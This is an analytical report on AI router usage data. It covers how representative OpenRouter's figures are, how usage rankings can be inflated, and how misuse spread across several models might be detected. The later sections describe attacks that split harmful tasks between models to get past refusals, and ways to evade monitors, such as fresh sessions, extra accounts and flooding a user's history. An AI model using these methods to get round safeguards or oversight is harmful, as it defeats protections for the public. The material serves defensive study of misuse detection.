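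Large companies often buy model access directly from a developer or cloud company, because they can negotiate discounts and may need particular legal terms. Much of this business goes to closed models, so router data makes open-weight models look more dominant than they are. Open-weight models had 73% of OpenRouter's tokens in early November. If Google's API traffic, presumably nearly all for closed models, were added to OpenRouter's October volume, the open-weight share of the combined total would be about 26%.

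Routers miss people who run open-weight models on their own hardware, which by itself would make router data understate the open-weight share of AI use. Aubakirova and colleagues found that small models were losing share on OpenRouter in 2025, but small models are the easiest to run at home, so their total use may still have grown. No published figure shows how much self-hosting there is. Self-hosting would have to be enormous to offset the API and enterprise traffic that routers also miss, so OpenRouter's open-weight share is probably well above the world's.

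Price also matters, because developers who want the cheapest adequate model have more reason to use a router than those content with one expensive model. EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026) reports that the average price per token fell by 83% and spending rose 7.6-fold from early January to mid-November. It puts price elasticity, the percentage by which use rises when prices fall by 1%, at 5.5 in the second quarter, which is extremely high, and 1.2 in the fourth. New customers arriving for other reasons would inflate both numbers.

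The 2025 study seems to contradict this. It found that a model priced 10% lower had only 0.5–0.7% more use, and concluded that demand was not very sensitive to price. But that analysis compared different models over the same period, and the expensive ones were often better, so it doesn't show how use changes when the price of a given model falls. Aubakirova and colleagues also excluded bring-your-own-key traffic from their cost analysis, which removed many customers with their own contracts.

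Free models make router traffic even less representative of AI use as a whole, because people use them for tasks they would never pay for. On August 26, more than a quarter of OpenRouter's tokens went to providers whose estimated revenue was zero. One entry labelled "Stealth", presumably for developers testing unannounced models, had 4 trillion tokens. When xAI made its models free in some consumer apps in late 2025, its traffic on OpenRouter shifted within weeks from mostly programming toward roleplay and general technology.

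The location data are based on where each account is billed. If a company in California runs a tutoring app for students in India, the app's traffic counts as American. Country figures therefore lean toward places where software companies are based. In the 2025 study, customers in Asia accounted for about 31% of spending by the end of the period, yet 83% of tokens were in English and only 5% in simplified Chinese. This may be partly because programmers everywhere tend to write code and instructions in English. The spending and language figures are poor estimates of where users live and what languages they speak.

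Long prompts dominate token counts. Programming requests in 2025 routinely contained more than 20,000 tokens, because coding tools send whole files along with the question. One programmer debugging a large project can account for more tokens than hundreds of people asking short questions. Long prompts would skew any token count, but the effect matters more on a service whose customers are mostly programmers.

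### What developers' own studies show

Two developers have published detailed studies of their own users. The 2025 editions are the fairest comparison with the 100-trillion-token study because they cover part of the same year.

Chatterji and colleagues classified about a million ChatGPT conversations from consumer accounts and found that 4.2% of messages were about programming. On OpenRouter, programming made up more than half of tokens by late November 2025, or about 22% of requests after adjusting for the length of programming prompts. Counting requests instead of tokens removes more than half of the gap, and the rest probably reflects a real difference between ChatGPT users and OpenRouter users.

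The gap is wider for roleplay. Games and roleplay made up 0.4% of ChatGPT messages. On OpenRouter, roleplay on open-weight models alone accounted for about a sixth of all tokens. Closed models handled 42% of roleplay, which suggests that roleplay's total share was roughly 30% of tokens. ChatGPT's figure may be as misleading as OpenRouter's, because people who want to talk to an invented character tend to use apps built for that. Some of those apps get their models through routers, and others run their own. The true share must lie between the two figures, but neither study narrows it down much.

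Anthropic's data come closer to OpenRouter's. The *Anthropic economic index report* (2025), by Appel, McCrory and colleagues, found that computing and mathematical tasks made up 36% of conversations in the Claude app and 44% of a sample of API traffic. On OpenRouter, programming and technology accounted for more than 80% of Claude's tokens. These shares aren't directly comparable, because Anthropic's are based on conversations and OpenRouter's on tokens. If computing tasks were 44% of requests and each was three and a half times as long as other requests, they would make up 73% of tokens.

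So OpenRouter's traffic may be a reasonable sample of one developer's API customers. However, the length ratio used here comes from all of OpenRouter's traffic, and Claude's could be different. Repeating this check for OpenAI and Google would be useful, but comparing a router's records with a large cloud company's for the same weeks and in the same units would be better.

### A reweighting example

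Survey researchers correct a lopsided sample by reweighting it. They divide the population into groups, estimate the answer within each group, and average the results in proportion to each group's true size. Suppose the question is what share of AI requests in 2025 were for programming, and that all requests came either from consumer chat apps or from developers' programs. Then

overall share = (consumer weight × consumer share) + (developer weight × developer share),

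where the two weights add up to 1.

Programming's share of use is 4.2% on ChatGPT, which can stand in for consumer apps, and 22% on OpenRouter, which can stand in for developers' programs. If 80% of requests came from consumer apps, programming's overall share would be 0.8 × 4.2% + 0.2 × 22%, or 7.8%. The table repeats the calculation for other weights, and with Anthropic's 44% in place of OpenRouter's 22%.

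| Requests from consumer apps | Programming share, using OpenRouter | Programming share, using Anthropic's API |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 13.1% | 24.1% |
| 80% | 7.8% | 12.2% |
| 95% | 5.1% | 6.2% |

If ChatGPT and OpenRouter were the only services, their volumes would give a consumer weight of about 82%, close to the middle row of the table. The real weight is unknown because other companies do not publish their request counts, but every result in the table is less than half the "more than 50%" figure based on OpenRouter's token count.

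Reweighting can correct a group's share of the total, but it can't make the sampled users typical of their group. The calculation assumes that OpenRouter's customers resemble developers who buy directly, and the Anthropic comparison supports this for only one company. The calculation also leaves out people who run models on their own machines, and reweighting can't fix this because neither study has data on them.

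### Which inferences survive

Some conclusions hold even if OpenRouter isn't representative. If a model processed 10 trillion tokens there in a week, it processed at least that many worldwide, barring errors in the count. The US standards agency may have needed only a minimum like this. But OpenRouter's figures don't give a maximum, because a model that is rare there may be very common elsewhere, as Claude was in August.

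Changes in router traffic shares over time are more trustworthy than the shares at any one time, but only if the group of customers stays the same. Open-weight models' share of OpenRouter traffic rose from 73% in the week of November 9 to 78% in the week of November 23. Hugging Face, whose router serves open-weight models, began sending its requests to OpenRouter on November 16. Some of the increase may therefore come from new customers rather than from existing customers switching models.

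OpenRouter hasn't published how much traffic Hugging Face brought, but to account for the whole increase, Hugging Face would have had to supply about 46 trillion of that week's 250 trillion tokens, or nearly a fifth. That seems too much for one partner in its second week, so existing customers probably also moved toward open-weight models.

OpenRouter could settle the question by calculating the share only for accounts that were active in both weeks. The same method would help explain the rise of agents. Agentic keys' share of tokens rose from 8% in October 2025 to 76% a year later, but the published totals do not show how much of this came from existing customers adopting agents and how much from new customers who arrived with them. Adoption by existing customers would be evidence that they are handing over more of their work, while the arrival of new ones might mean only that people who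 already ran agents had found a cheaper way to pay for them. A fixed group of accounts would also be biased, since customers who stay for a year are probably heavier users than those who leave.

A pattern is also more believable if it appears on several routers with different customers. *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (Kitson, 2026) reports that open-weight models processed 56% of tokens in August 2026 on a gateway run by the software company Vercel, so the move to open-weight models is not limited to OpenRouter. But Vercel's customers, like OpenRouter's, are programmers who want to switch models easily, and agreement between the two routers does not correct for their shared bias toward such users.

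In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) studied a third router, the Chinese service AI Ping, where they work. They found that older versions of models stayed in use after newer ones came out, as on OpenRouter. Since the two services have quite different customers, this habit is probably common among people who build software on AI models. Li, He and colleagues are also more careful than OpenRouter about what their numbers mean. They state which population each statistic covers and what it counts, such as requests, and warn readers not to treat the results as "global market shares".

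## How usage rankings can be manipulated

Usage rankings seem harder to fake than rankings based on votes because people usually have to pay to use a model, though some models cost very little. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) tested strategic voting and similar tricks on data from LMArena, which ranks models by people's preferences, but not on the live site. It found that the tricks could change models' rankings substantially at little cost. The programmer Simon Willison reports that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy proposed OpenRouter's usage figures as an alternative in response to earlier doubts about LMArena.

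A model can rise in OpenRouter's rankings because of bias, marketing or manipulation rather than quality, and all three can produce the same curve on a chart. The rankings have an unintended bias toward cheap models because many of OpenRouter's customers want them. Marketing is deliberate but honest, as when a developer gives a model away for a few weeks and people use it for work they wanted done anyway. Manipulation means generating or disguising traffic to change the published figures.

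### How the rankings work

OpenRouter adds up the prompt and answer tokens each model processes and ranks models by the total. It leaves out requests that customers keep private, and it gives the free version of a model its own row. A separate chart shows each developer's share of requests. Neither the ranking nor the chart measures the number of users or how much they spend.

The leader in a usage ranking can depend on whether it counts tokens or requests. In the week to December 6, Chinese models in the top ten processed 6.4 times as many tokens as American ones, according to 央广网's *中国大模型调用量连续32周霸榜，DeepSeek拿下两项第一* (2026). But four American developers had 46.9% of requests, compared with 43.9% for four Chinese developers. Headlines tend to use the token count. Yicai Global covers the token count as a contest between countries, and such publicity gives developers a reason to want a high rank.

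OpenRouter's "trending" list is much easier to enter. It ranks models by their percentage growth over a week, and any model with at least a million tokens qualifies. In early December, a version of GPT-5 Mini was sixth on the list with 9.24 million tokens, about as many as 107 average agentic requests use.

OpenRouter's *App Attribution* explains that a program identifies itself by sending its web address in a header, a line of information attached to each request, and OpenRouter credits the tokens to that address. Other headers set the application's display name and category. The documentation mentions no check that the sender controls the address, so a program could presumably credit its traffic to someone else's application. A program that sends no address does not appear in the application rankings. This may matter more for safety than inflated numbers, because the maker of a risky agent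 can avoid attention by omitting the address.

A single customer can also dominate a small application's figures. Willison (2025), in *Usage charts for my LLM tool against OpenRouter*, noticed that Qwen3 14B had processed 480 million tokens in a month through a plugin he wrote. He guessed that someone had been running a lot of traffic through it.

### Free launches

Offering a model for free is the best-documented way to change the rankings. Aubakirova and colleagues left xAI out of their chart of programming use by developer because xAI had offered its models for free during part of the period. They mention no such exclusion for their best-known finding, that programming had grown to more than 50% of tokens. Programming often made up more than 80% of xAI's traffic, so free use probably raised the overall programming share too.

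MiniMax, a Chinese developer, provides the clearest comparison of usage before and after a free period ended. Its M3.1 Flash processed 13.7 trillion tokens in its last free week and 6.23 trillion in the next, a fall of 55%, according to DoNews' *周Token消耗榜丨DeepSeek独占平台四分之一，三位匿名模型“转正”后走向分化*. By the week ending December 7, usage had fallen to 4.64 trillion. Competition from newer models may explain some of the later decline, but most of the traffic in the last free week evidently depended on the model being free.

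A free launch can also lead to lasting paid use. In August, an anonymous free model called Ox Alpha processed 11.6 trillion tokens within three days of its release, enough to tie for first place that week. DoNews' *周Token消耗榜丨调用量整体大涨24%，神秘模型Ox Alpha空降榜首* (2026) attributes more than half of OpenRouter's growth that week to Ox Alpha. The model turned out to be GLM 5.3 Flash, from the Chinese developer Z.ai. The paid version ranked third in early December, with 12.6 trillion tokens a week.

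Readers of the rankings can't always tell which models are free. OpenRouter marks Nvidia's entry "(free)", but its October table for the previous month listed Space Bunny Alpha, the anonymous version of MiniMax's model, with 46.9 trillion tokens and without that label. Some free traffic also doesn't reflect a customer's choice of model. OpenRouter's *Free Models Router* (2026) describes a service that picks a free model at random from those able to handle the request.

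Free traffic is poor evidence that customers value a model, but a free model with weak safeguards can do as much harm as a paid one. A safety agency should therefore count free traffic when deciding which models to test.

### Discounts and defaults

Discounts work in a similar way but are harder to spot. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna led the rankings in mid-September after a promotional price cut. DoNews' *周Token消耗榜丨146万亿创新高，“太空兔”领衔4款新模型入榜* (2026) reports that OpenAI then priced its successor, GPT-6 Luna, at half the promotional price. Outsiders don't know what either model costs to run, so they can't tell whether its low price reflects a subsidy or an efficient model.

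Temporary discounts may be common. *OpenRouter price changes* (overfeed.news, 2026) recorded 732 changes to the listed prices of 421 paid models over 90 days, and about four in ten of those changes returned a model to an earlier price. The site did not record the reasons, but ordinary competition could explain most of the changes, since 97% involved open-weight models, which many companies can sell.

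Default settings can shift traffic between models without a change in price. If a coding tool comes with a model already selected, many users will presumably keep it. Hermes Agent, the most used application in the week to October 11, accounted for 11.6 trillion tokens (张, 2026, *周Token消耗榜丨阶跃星辰冲进前四，DeepSeek一个模*). If its makers had changed the default model and half of that traffic had followed, the new model would have gained 5.8 trillion tokens, more than the tenth-ranked model's total that week. Paying for such a change would be a form of marketing, and it would be hard to detect if neither side disclosed the payment.

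Model developers can also raise a model's ranking by redirecting existing customers to it. 张 suggests that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash led partly because DeepSeek sent it all calls for an older model, V4 Pro. When DeepSeek later released V4.1 Flash 1017, customers could switch to it without changing their code. In the week to November 1, the new version's traffic rose 43%, but the combined traffic of the two V4.1 versions rose only 22%, so much of the new version's growth came from customers moving from one DeepSeek model to another. Its token count still shows how far any flaw in it could spread.

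### The price of a trillion tokens

A company could try to raise its place in the rankings by buying tokens. The 2025 study lists a small model, Qwen 2 7B Instruct, at an average of $0.052 per million tokens, so a trillion tokens would cost $52,000. This calculation does not show that any company has done so.

In August, when OpenRouter was handling 10 trillion tokens a day, $52,000 a day would have bought traffic equal to a tenth of its volume. By late November it was handling about 36 trillion a day, and the same money would have bought less than 3%. The table applies the same price per token to the December rankings.

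| What the tokens would match | Tokens | Cost at $0.052 per million | OpenRouter's 5.5% fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sixth place on the trending list | 9.24 million | $0.48 | $0.03 |
| A trillion tokens | 1 trillion | $52,000 | $2,860 |
| Tenth place for the week | 3.72 trillion | $193,000 | $10,600 |
| First place for the week | 77.8 trillion | $4.05 million | $223,000 |

An inference provider would pay much less to buy from itself through OpenRouter than an outside buyer would. OpenRouter bills requests at the provider's list price and charges standard customers a 5.5% fee when they buy credits, according to *OpenRouter Reviews, Pricing & Alternatives*, a page on the software directory Tools.us.org. An outside buyer would pay both. A provider that named its own endpoint in every request would get the list price back as revenue, so its real costs would be the fee and the computing.

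Repeating one long prompt would reduce the computing cost, because most of the text would come from the provider's cache. OpenRouter reports that customers pay nearly eight times as much for an uncached input token as for a cached one, yet both count equally toward a model's rank. Agents often resend text for legitimate reasons, so a padded prompt could look like ordinary agent traffic.

These figures are a lower bound for most models. Few people would believe that a small model from 2024 had suddenly become the most popular, and a larger one would cost more to run. OpenRouter could also notice one account sending trillions of tokens to a single endpoint, so a company trying to avoid detection would have to spread its purchases over many accounts.

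Request counts are even cheaper to inflate. Sending the 97.5 million requests that the US agency CAISI cited for one model would cost about $500 at the same price if each used 100 tokens. It would cost about $76,000 at OpenRouter's average of about 15,000 tokens per request. Nothing suggests that anyone inflated CAISI's figure, but an agency relying on such a figure should ask how many accounts produced it.

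### Whether anyone has done it

There appears to be no public proof that any company has secretly inflated its OpenRouter ranking. In the documented cases, companies raised their rankings through free launches and price cuts, which brought in real customers. The lack of proof is only weak reassurance, because detecting self-generated traffic would usually require account-level records that OpenRouter does not release.

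When a high ranking by volume attracts money, people may fake the volume. Some cryptocurrency traders do this through wash trading, in which they trade with themselves to make a coin look popular. *A Midsummer Meme's Dream* (2025) studied wash trading among meme coins, which have little use beyond speculation. Each operation involved fewer than three traders on average, and the median trading volume was $830. The trades raised a coin's position on sites such as DexScreener, which sorts coins by volume.

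The comparison with OpenRouter is imperfect because a coin's promoter can profit immediately by selling to newcomers, while an AI developer would have to turn publicity into customers or investment. A place in OpenRouter's weekly top ten also costs far more than $830. The trending list is closer to the meme-coin case, because a place on it could cost only a few dollars.

### The interests of the publishers

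OpenRouter benefits from high usage totals. It earns a fee on the credits customers buy, including any they spend on inflating a ranking, and its usage data helps attract customers. Marks describes providing that data as one of the platform's two main functions. The free anonymous models that distort the rankings also increase the totals OpenRouter reports for itself.

Andreessen Horowitz had invested in OpenRouter, the subject of the 2025 study. Malika Aubakirova, who works at the firm, designed the analysis, carried it out and prepared the paper. The PDF lists the authors' employers but omits the investment. Eight months later, Stripe agreed to buy OpenRouter for several times its earlier reported valuation. There is no evidence that Andreessen Horowitz's financial interest changed any number in the study. It is more likely to have affected the framing, such as the claim that OpenRouter's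 traffic is representative.

A parent company's opinions about particular models could also influence customers. Stripe's chief executive, Patrick Collison, publicly called Ox Alpha "very impressive" within a week of the company announcing its purchase of the platform, according to DoNews. One compliment doesn't prove favouritism, but the model was then competing anonymously for first place on the platform.

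When OpenRouter announced the sale, it promised to give users "every model on equal footing" and said that no model, provider or parent company would change this. This commitment does not cover looking for inflated traffic. OpenRouter deserves credit for warning readers that its rankings do not measure quality, users or spending.

### Making the figures harder to inflate

Excluding free traffic would remove the largest known distortion. OpenRouter already calculates paid tokens separately and reports that they grew 52-fold between early January and late November. Total weekly tokens grew about 39-fold over roughly the same period, so free launches can't explain the year's growth. However, a ranking of paid use alone would leave out the anonymous free models that safety researchers most need to know about, so OpenRouter should publish both paid and total tokens for each model. A company could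 still inflate both figures by buying from itself, because that traffic would count as paid.

Ranking models by spending instead of tokens would make manipulation more expensive, but even a small company could still afford it. OpenRouter reports that customers using agentic keys paid about $0.12 per million tokens in the week of November 9. Combined with those keys' shares of tokens and spending, that price implies that customers were spending roughly $6 million a day in total by late November, about a quarter of Vantage's estimate. A provider faking 1% of that spending by buying from itself would lose about $3,300 a day in fees, compared with about $1,000 for faking 1% of tokens at the $0.052 price. A spending ranking would also give little weight to cheap models, even those that many people use. OpenRouter already ranks the leading models for each task by spending, so readers can at least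 compare that ranking with the one by tokens.

Counting paying accounts would stop one heavy customer from dominating a model's total. Each fake account would need a login and a payment, and Stripe's experience with payment fraud should help OpenRouter find groups of them. But an application with a million users may use a single account, so this method would make some very widely used models look obscure.

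Retention is less inflated by launch promotions, because people who came only for a free model tend to leave. But it takes months to measure, which is too slow for a government assessing a new release. It is also easy to fake if any activity counts. Aubakirova and colleagues counted users as retained in a month if they returned that month, even after a gap, so a fake account might need to make only one cheap request a month to be counted.

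An outside audit is the only one of these remedies that could reliably expose a provider buying from itself. The auditor would need account and payment records but not prompts. For each leading model, it could calculate what share of tokens came from the ten largest accounts and what share came from accounts linked to the developer or inference provider, then publish only those percentages. A company working through unconnected intermediaries might still escape detection. OpenRouter could publish the ten-account figure without waiting for an auditor, and readers could then see whether a surge came from thousands of customers or from a handful.

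## Recording and detecting misuse across many models

An auditor could look for inflated traffic in a router's account and payment records without reading any prompts. Detecting people who use AI to do harm is harder because it usually requires the text of their requests, and a request may look innocent until someone compares it with others. A router receives an account's requests to every model but normally stores only metadata. Developers often keep the text for a while, but only for requests to their own models.

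### Who can see what

Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters an example of the problem, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*. Someone asks about the weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation, then asks about remote access, or about what security tools can detect, in a later one. A network administrator might ask either question, but together they could point to a planned break-in.

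Houze was talking about two conversations with OpenAI's models. Suppose instead that the person uses an application connected to a router and sends the question about software to developer A's model and the question about security tools to developer B's. Both developers run their own models.

| Company | What it knows about the user | What it receives |
|---|---|---|
| Application | An account, and perhaps a phone number or payment details | Both questions |
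| Router | The application's account, and an identifier for the user if the application sends one | Both questions |
| Developer A | That the request came from the router, and perhaps a scrambled identifier | The question about software |
| Developer B | That the request came from the router, and perhaps a scrambled identifier | The question about security tools |

The application's operator is best placed to connect the two questions, because it has both and knows the user. But many applications are small, and the operator may be the person planning the break-in, since an application can be just a short script with an API key. The router is the next best placed. Neither developer can connect the questions from its own records, because each has only one of them.

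Routers also scatter requests when nobody is hiding anything. A router may send two conversations with the same model to different inference providers, so neither provider has both.

The same thing can happen with a closed model such as Claude. Anthropic requires that requests to its most capable models be stored, but according to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, the stored text stays in Amazon's cloud if the request went through Amazon Bedrock, and in Google's if it went through Google.

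### Harm from combinations of safe models

*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) gives a precise account of how an attacker can split a task between models. The attacker gives the difficult but harmless parts to a capable model with strong safeguards, and the easy but harmful parts to a weaker model that rarely refuses. The capable model never breaks its rules, so training it to refuse more reliably would not stop the attack.

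One experiment tested whether an attacker could combine models to plant security flaws in code. It used 100 programming problems, each paired with three possible flaws. One of Anthropic's Claude 3 models wrote working code, and one of five open-weight models then edited it to add the flaw. GPT-4 judged the results. The largest gain came from combining Claude 3 Opus with Llama 2 70B. Together they succeeded in 43% of cases, while neither managed more than about 3% alone. Mistral 7B succeeded in 24% of cases alone and 50% with Opus.

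Those models are now outdated, but the method also worked on much stronger ones. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, built a set of 50 multiple-choice biology questions that models with strong safeguards refused and weak models usually got wrong. GPT-5 scored 1.3% when asked directly, mostly because it refused to answer. The researchers then had a small open-weight model break each question into innocent-looking ones, put those to GPT-5 and work out the answer from the replies. The score rose to 45%, and to 51% after they trained the small model to ask better questions. Guessing accounts for some of the correct answers but can't explain the increase.

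Each attack sent the capable model at most twelve requests per question, and twelve polite requests about biology would not stand out in any developer's logs.

A router might not have the whole record either. Brown and colleagues assume that the attacker runs the weak model on a personal computer, in which case the router would handle only the innocent requests to the stronger model. It would handle the requests to both models only if the attacker used one account for everything because it was convenient.

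Real attackers combine models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) describes two operations, apparently from China, that used or tried to use models from OpenAI and another American developer. Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) reports that a group of Chinese-language accounts used ChatGPT to refine phishing automation that they wanted to run on DeepSeek. By February 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) was warning that attackers may use different models at different points in an operation. In these cases, OpenAI found part of the activity on its own service, and its descriptions don't mention a router.

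Developers can reconstruct some of these operations without a router. According to Axios, OpenAI confirmed that one actor it had disrupted was the same one Anthropic had flagged separately. But each company already had reason to suspect the actor. If each had seen only parts of the operation that looked harmless on their own, neither would have had anything to report to the other.

### Detecting a divided project

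In *Magnet*, Isak and Dressman (2026) measured how much splitting a harmful project into parts helps an attacker and how much reassembling the parts helps a defender. They gave nine models two projects, one involving phishing and the other an incendiary device. The average success rate was 18.7% when a model received the whole project at once, 26% when it received the parts one after another in the same conversation, and 37.4% when each part went to a fresh session with no memory of the others. Two models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4, showed no meaningful increase.

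They then compared three ways of detecting such attacks in 336 test cases:

- Judging each session alone caught 44.6% of attacks.
- Judging the 20 most suspicious messages from all of a user's sessions together caught 72.0%.
- Magnet, their own method, caught 75.0%.

Magnet starts with an expert-written list of the components that a known kind of attack requires. An AI model reads the answers from each session and marks any components they contain. The marks accumulate under the user's ID, and Magnet flags the user when the marks cover a set share of any attack's components. An attacker can't erase a mark by adding innocent conversations or repeating old ones. When the researchers flooded a user's history with copies of one session, the 20-message method's detection rate fell from 59% to 43%, while Magnet's stayed between 62% and 73%.

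About 95% of Magnet's flags were correct in the main comparison. Attacks were common in the test data but are rare in real traffic, so a much larger share of flags would be false alarms in practice. Magnet can detect only attacks whose components an expert has already listed.

For routers, the most important limits are that each attacker used the same user ID for every session and sent each project to models from a single family. Isak and Dressman expect an attacker to do better by sending each part to whichever model is worst at spotting it, but leave testing this to future work. A router's account could link the parts sent to different developers. However, Magnet does not show that 75% of attacks divided this way would be caught.

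A monitor also has to raise the alarm at the right moment, after there is enough evidence to justify it but before the attacker has the answers. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) tested monitors on sequences of requests that add up to something harmful, using Google's Gemma 4 26B, a fairly small open-weight model, as the judge. The monitors with a workable alarm threshold caught 78% to 96% of the harmful sequences. They scored between 0.06 and 0.50 on a stricter measure that accounts for where in the sequence the alarm comes, and the monitor that caught the most sequences scored only 0.17.

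An attacker can defeat all of this by opening a second router account or by buying one developer's model directly. Isak and Dressman suggest linking accounts through details that are harder to get many of, such as payment methods, devices and internet addresses. OpenRouter's *Enterprise Access Agreement* lists the internet addresses of a customer's users among the data OpenRouter receives, and forbids one person from opening several accounts to get around limits. Customers who pay with a cryptocurrency wallet are harder to trace than those who pay by card.

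Careful attackers would probably get past a router's monitoring, but some attackers are careless. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes an Iranian state-sponsored group that asked Gemini for help with a script containing the address of the group's control server and the encryption key. Google used this information to disrupt the group's campaign.

### Tracing and banning an end user

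When a developer finds misuse in traffic from a router, how precisely it can respond depends on the identifiers attached to the requests. If an application doesn't give OpenRouter user identifiers to hash and pass on, all the application's users share one identity at the provider, and a block caused by one user can cut off the whole account.

Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* explains that the company's router similarly forwards the application's identifier to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and keeps the same value when a request fails on one model and moves to another. If two developers compared the identifiers they had blocked, they could therefore discover that they had blocked the same user, but not the user's name. OpenRouter's documentation does not specify whether every provider receives the same hash.

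Developers can block a user without knowing who the user is. OpenAI's *Safety checks* says the company blocks a user's identifier after a clear violation, so that later requests carrying it fail. OpenAI may currently do this for suspicious activity in biology or chemistry, and it cannot unblock an individual identifier. If an organisation's requests keep reaching a high risk level, OpenAI sends a warning and, usually after seven days, ends its access to GPT-5. Because a marketplace router's customers share its account, the router has a strong reason to deal with the worst of them before OpenAI does.

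To identify the person, a developer would have to trace the request back through the router and the application. The router can match the hash to a customer's account, and the application can match its own identifier to a user. Each step requires a company's cooperation or a legal order. OpenRouter's enterprise agreement provides for the start of this process by letting model providers report violations to OpenRouter. Either company may then suspend the customer's access to that model without notice.

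Applications make up the identifiers, so a developer has to trust them to do it honestly. An honest application with a million users can help the developer block one of them, at least until that person opens a new account. An attacker who writes the application can attach a new identifier to every request, so that each one seems to come from a different person. Identifiers are useful mainly for protecting honest applications from their own users. Against a dishonest application, the router's record of the account is better evidence, because someone has to keep paying for the account's requests.

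### Who keeps the text, and for how long

OpenRouter sorts endpoints into three tiers according to what their providers do with text.

| Tier | What the provider may keep | Use for training |
|---|---|---|
| Zero data retention (ZDR) | Nothing routinely, once it has processed the request | No |
| Safety Retention | Prompts and responses from any request, but only to prevent abuse | No |
| Other retention | Prompts and responses, for the period in the provider's policy | Possible, if OpenRouter marks the provider as one that may train |

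OpenRouter states that its "Safety Retention" tier limits the purposes for which a provider may keep text, but doesn't require a request to be flagged as suspicious first. OpenRouter itself also reserves the right to keep text sent to endpoints in this tier. With that text, it could compare requests sent to different models through these endpoints, but its documentation doesn't describe any such comparison.

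The default settings matter because most people never change them. When an enterprise customer asks for ZDR, OpenRouter uses only ZDR endpoints. For ordinary customers who ask for ZDR, OpenRouter may also use Safety Retention endpoints unless they have excluded them, so a programmer who marks a request "ZDR" may be sending it to a company that can store it. The setting also doesn't cover outside tools such as web search. If OpenRouter can't establish a company's policy, it assumes that the company both keeps text and trains on it.

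Google is the main reason many customers will encounter the middle tier. Since October 18, 2026, it has required Safety Retention for its models on Vertex, its cloud catalogue. Its practice is narrower than the tier allows. Google keeps no prompts by default, but it may keep prompts flagged by its safety classifiers for up to 90 days. According to Google Cloud, authorised employees may read a flagged prompt and ask the customer about it. Customers with a negotiated master agreement are exempt by default. If the request came through OpenRouter's own account, Google's customer is OpenRouter, which normally has no copy of the prompt and may not know who wrote it.

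Since June 9, 2026, Anthropic has required every prompt and response for Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5 and their successors to be stored for 30 days, including on other companies' clouds. It argues that some attacks, such as sending hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one will work, are visible only across many requests. By default, no Anthropic employee can read the stored text. A small group of approved reviewers can do so through a controlled process, for instance after an automated flag, and a log they cannot alter records each access.

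Customers objected. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* pointed out that the rule overrode zero-retention agreements that companies had already negotiated. Anthropic had predicted in a risk report, quoted by Axios, that the policy would be unpopular and that the company might lose business, particularly if competitors did not follow.

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (August 19, 2026) previewed Private Safety Processing, which is designed to find patterns across requests without giving OpenAI staff any text. The text stays in storage the customer controls, or on OpenAI's servers under encryption keys only the customer has. Automated systems compare related requests and send OpenAI the category and severity of any alert. The customer gets the full alert and can share the text to appeal.

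OpenAI now lists this among its options for approved customers, and keeps ordinary customers' abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days. It can also impose Safety Retention on particular customers, which means it keeps text that its classifiers flag, and staff may read that text. This is narrower than OpenRouter's tier of the same name because it covers only flagged text.

Anthropic has since relaxed its data retention requirement. Anthropic's *Covered Models* shows that 30-day retention remains the default, although CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* presents the change as a reversal. Eligible customers can temporarily use the Fable models with zero data retention for internal business applications. They are then supposed to move to a system that lets them keep the monitoring data in cloud storage they control, which resembles OpenAI's design.

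These systems are hard to use with a router. OpenAI's design assumes that its customer can store the prompts, and for most router traffic OpenAI's customer is the router. OpenRouter would have to start storing other people's text or persuade each of its own customers to set up storage. More fundamentally, all three policies let a developer look further back in its own traffic but not see anyone else's. If the person in Houze's example used models from two developers, each developer could keep its half for 30 days and still find nothing.

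### Documented misuse of shared access

The clearest case involving a router is malware that Google Threat Intelligence Group calls PROMPTSTEAL and Ukrainian authorities call LAMEHUG. APT28, a hacking group backed by the Russian government, used it against Ukraine in 2025. The program was disguised as an image generator. It used Hugging Face's API to request Windows commands from an open-weight model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, that would collect documents and information about the computer, and then ran whatever the model returned. Google described it as the first malware it had observed querying a language model in a live operation.

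The malware probably used stolen access tokens, about 270 of them according to VentureBeat's *Black Hat 2025 ChatGPT Copilot DeepSeek now create malware*. Hugging Face's records would therefore have pointed to the customers whose tokens were stolen, and banning them would have punished the victims of the theft. The prompts were a better clue, because a request for commands that list a computer's hardware is ordinary administrative work, but nearly identical requests from hundreds of unrelated accounts are suspicious. Finding that pattern requires comparing the text of prompts, or at least some fingerprint of it, across customers.

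In the largest documented case, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of secretly training their models on Claude's answers, a technique called distillation. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, or roughly 670 per account, and attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax. Within 24 hours of Anthropic releasing a new model during the campaign, MiniMax had redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model.

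Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the developers bought it from relays, unauthorised resellers that Anthropic calls proxy services. One relay ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the requests used for copying with those of unrelated customers. It spread a few customers' traffic over thousands of accounts, so the traffic looked like it came from many small users.

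Anthropic still found the campaigns by matching internet addresses, payment methods and the timing of requests, and by noticing the same narrow prompts arriving tens of thousands of times. In some cases, other companies that had observed the same actors confirmed its findings. Anthropic is not a neutral source, because it competes with the developers it accuses and uses the episode to argue for export controls on chips, but its account is specific about how it detected the campaigns.

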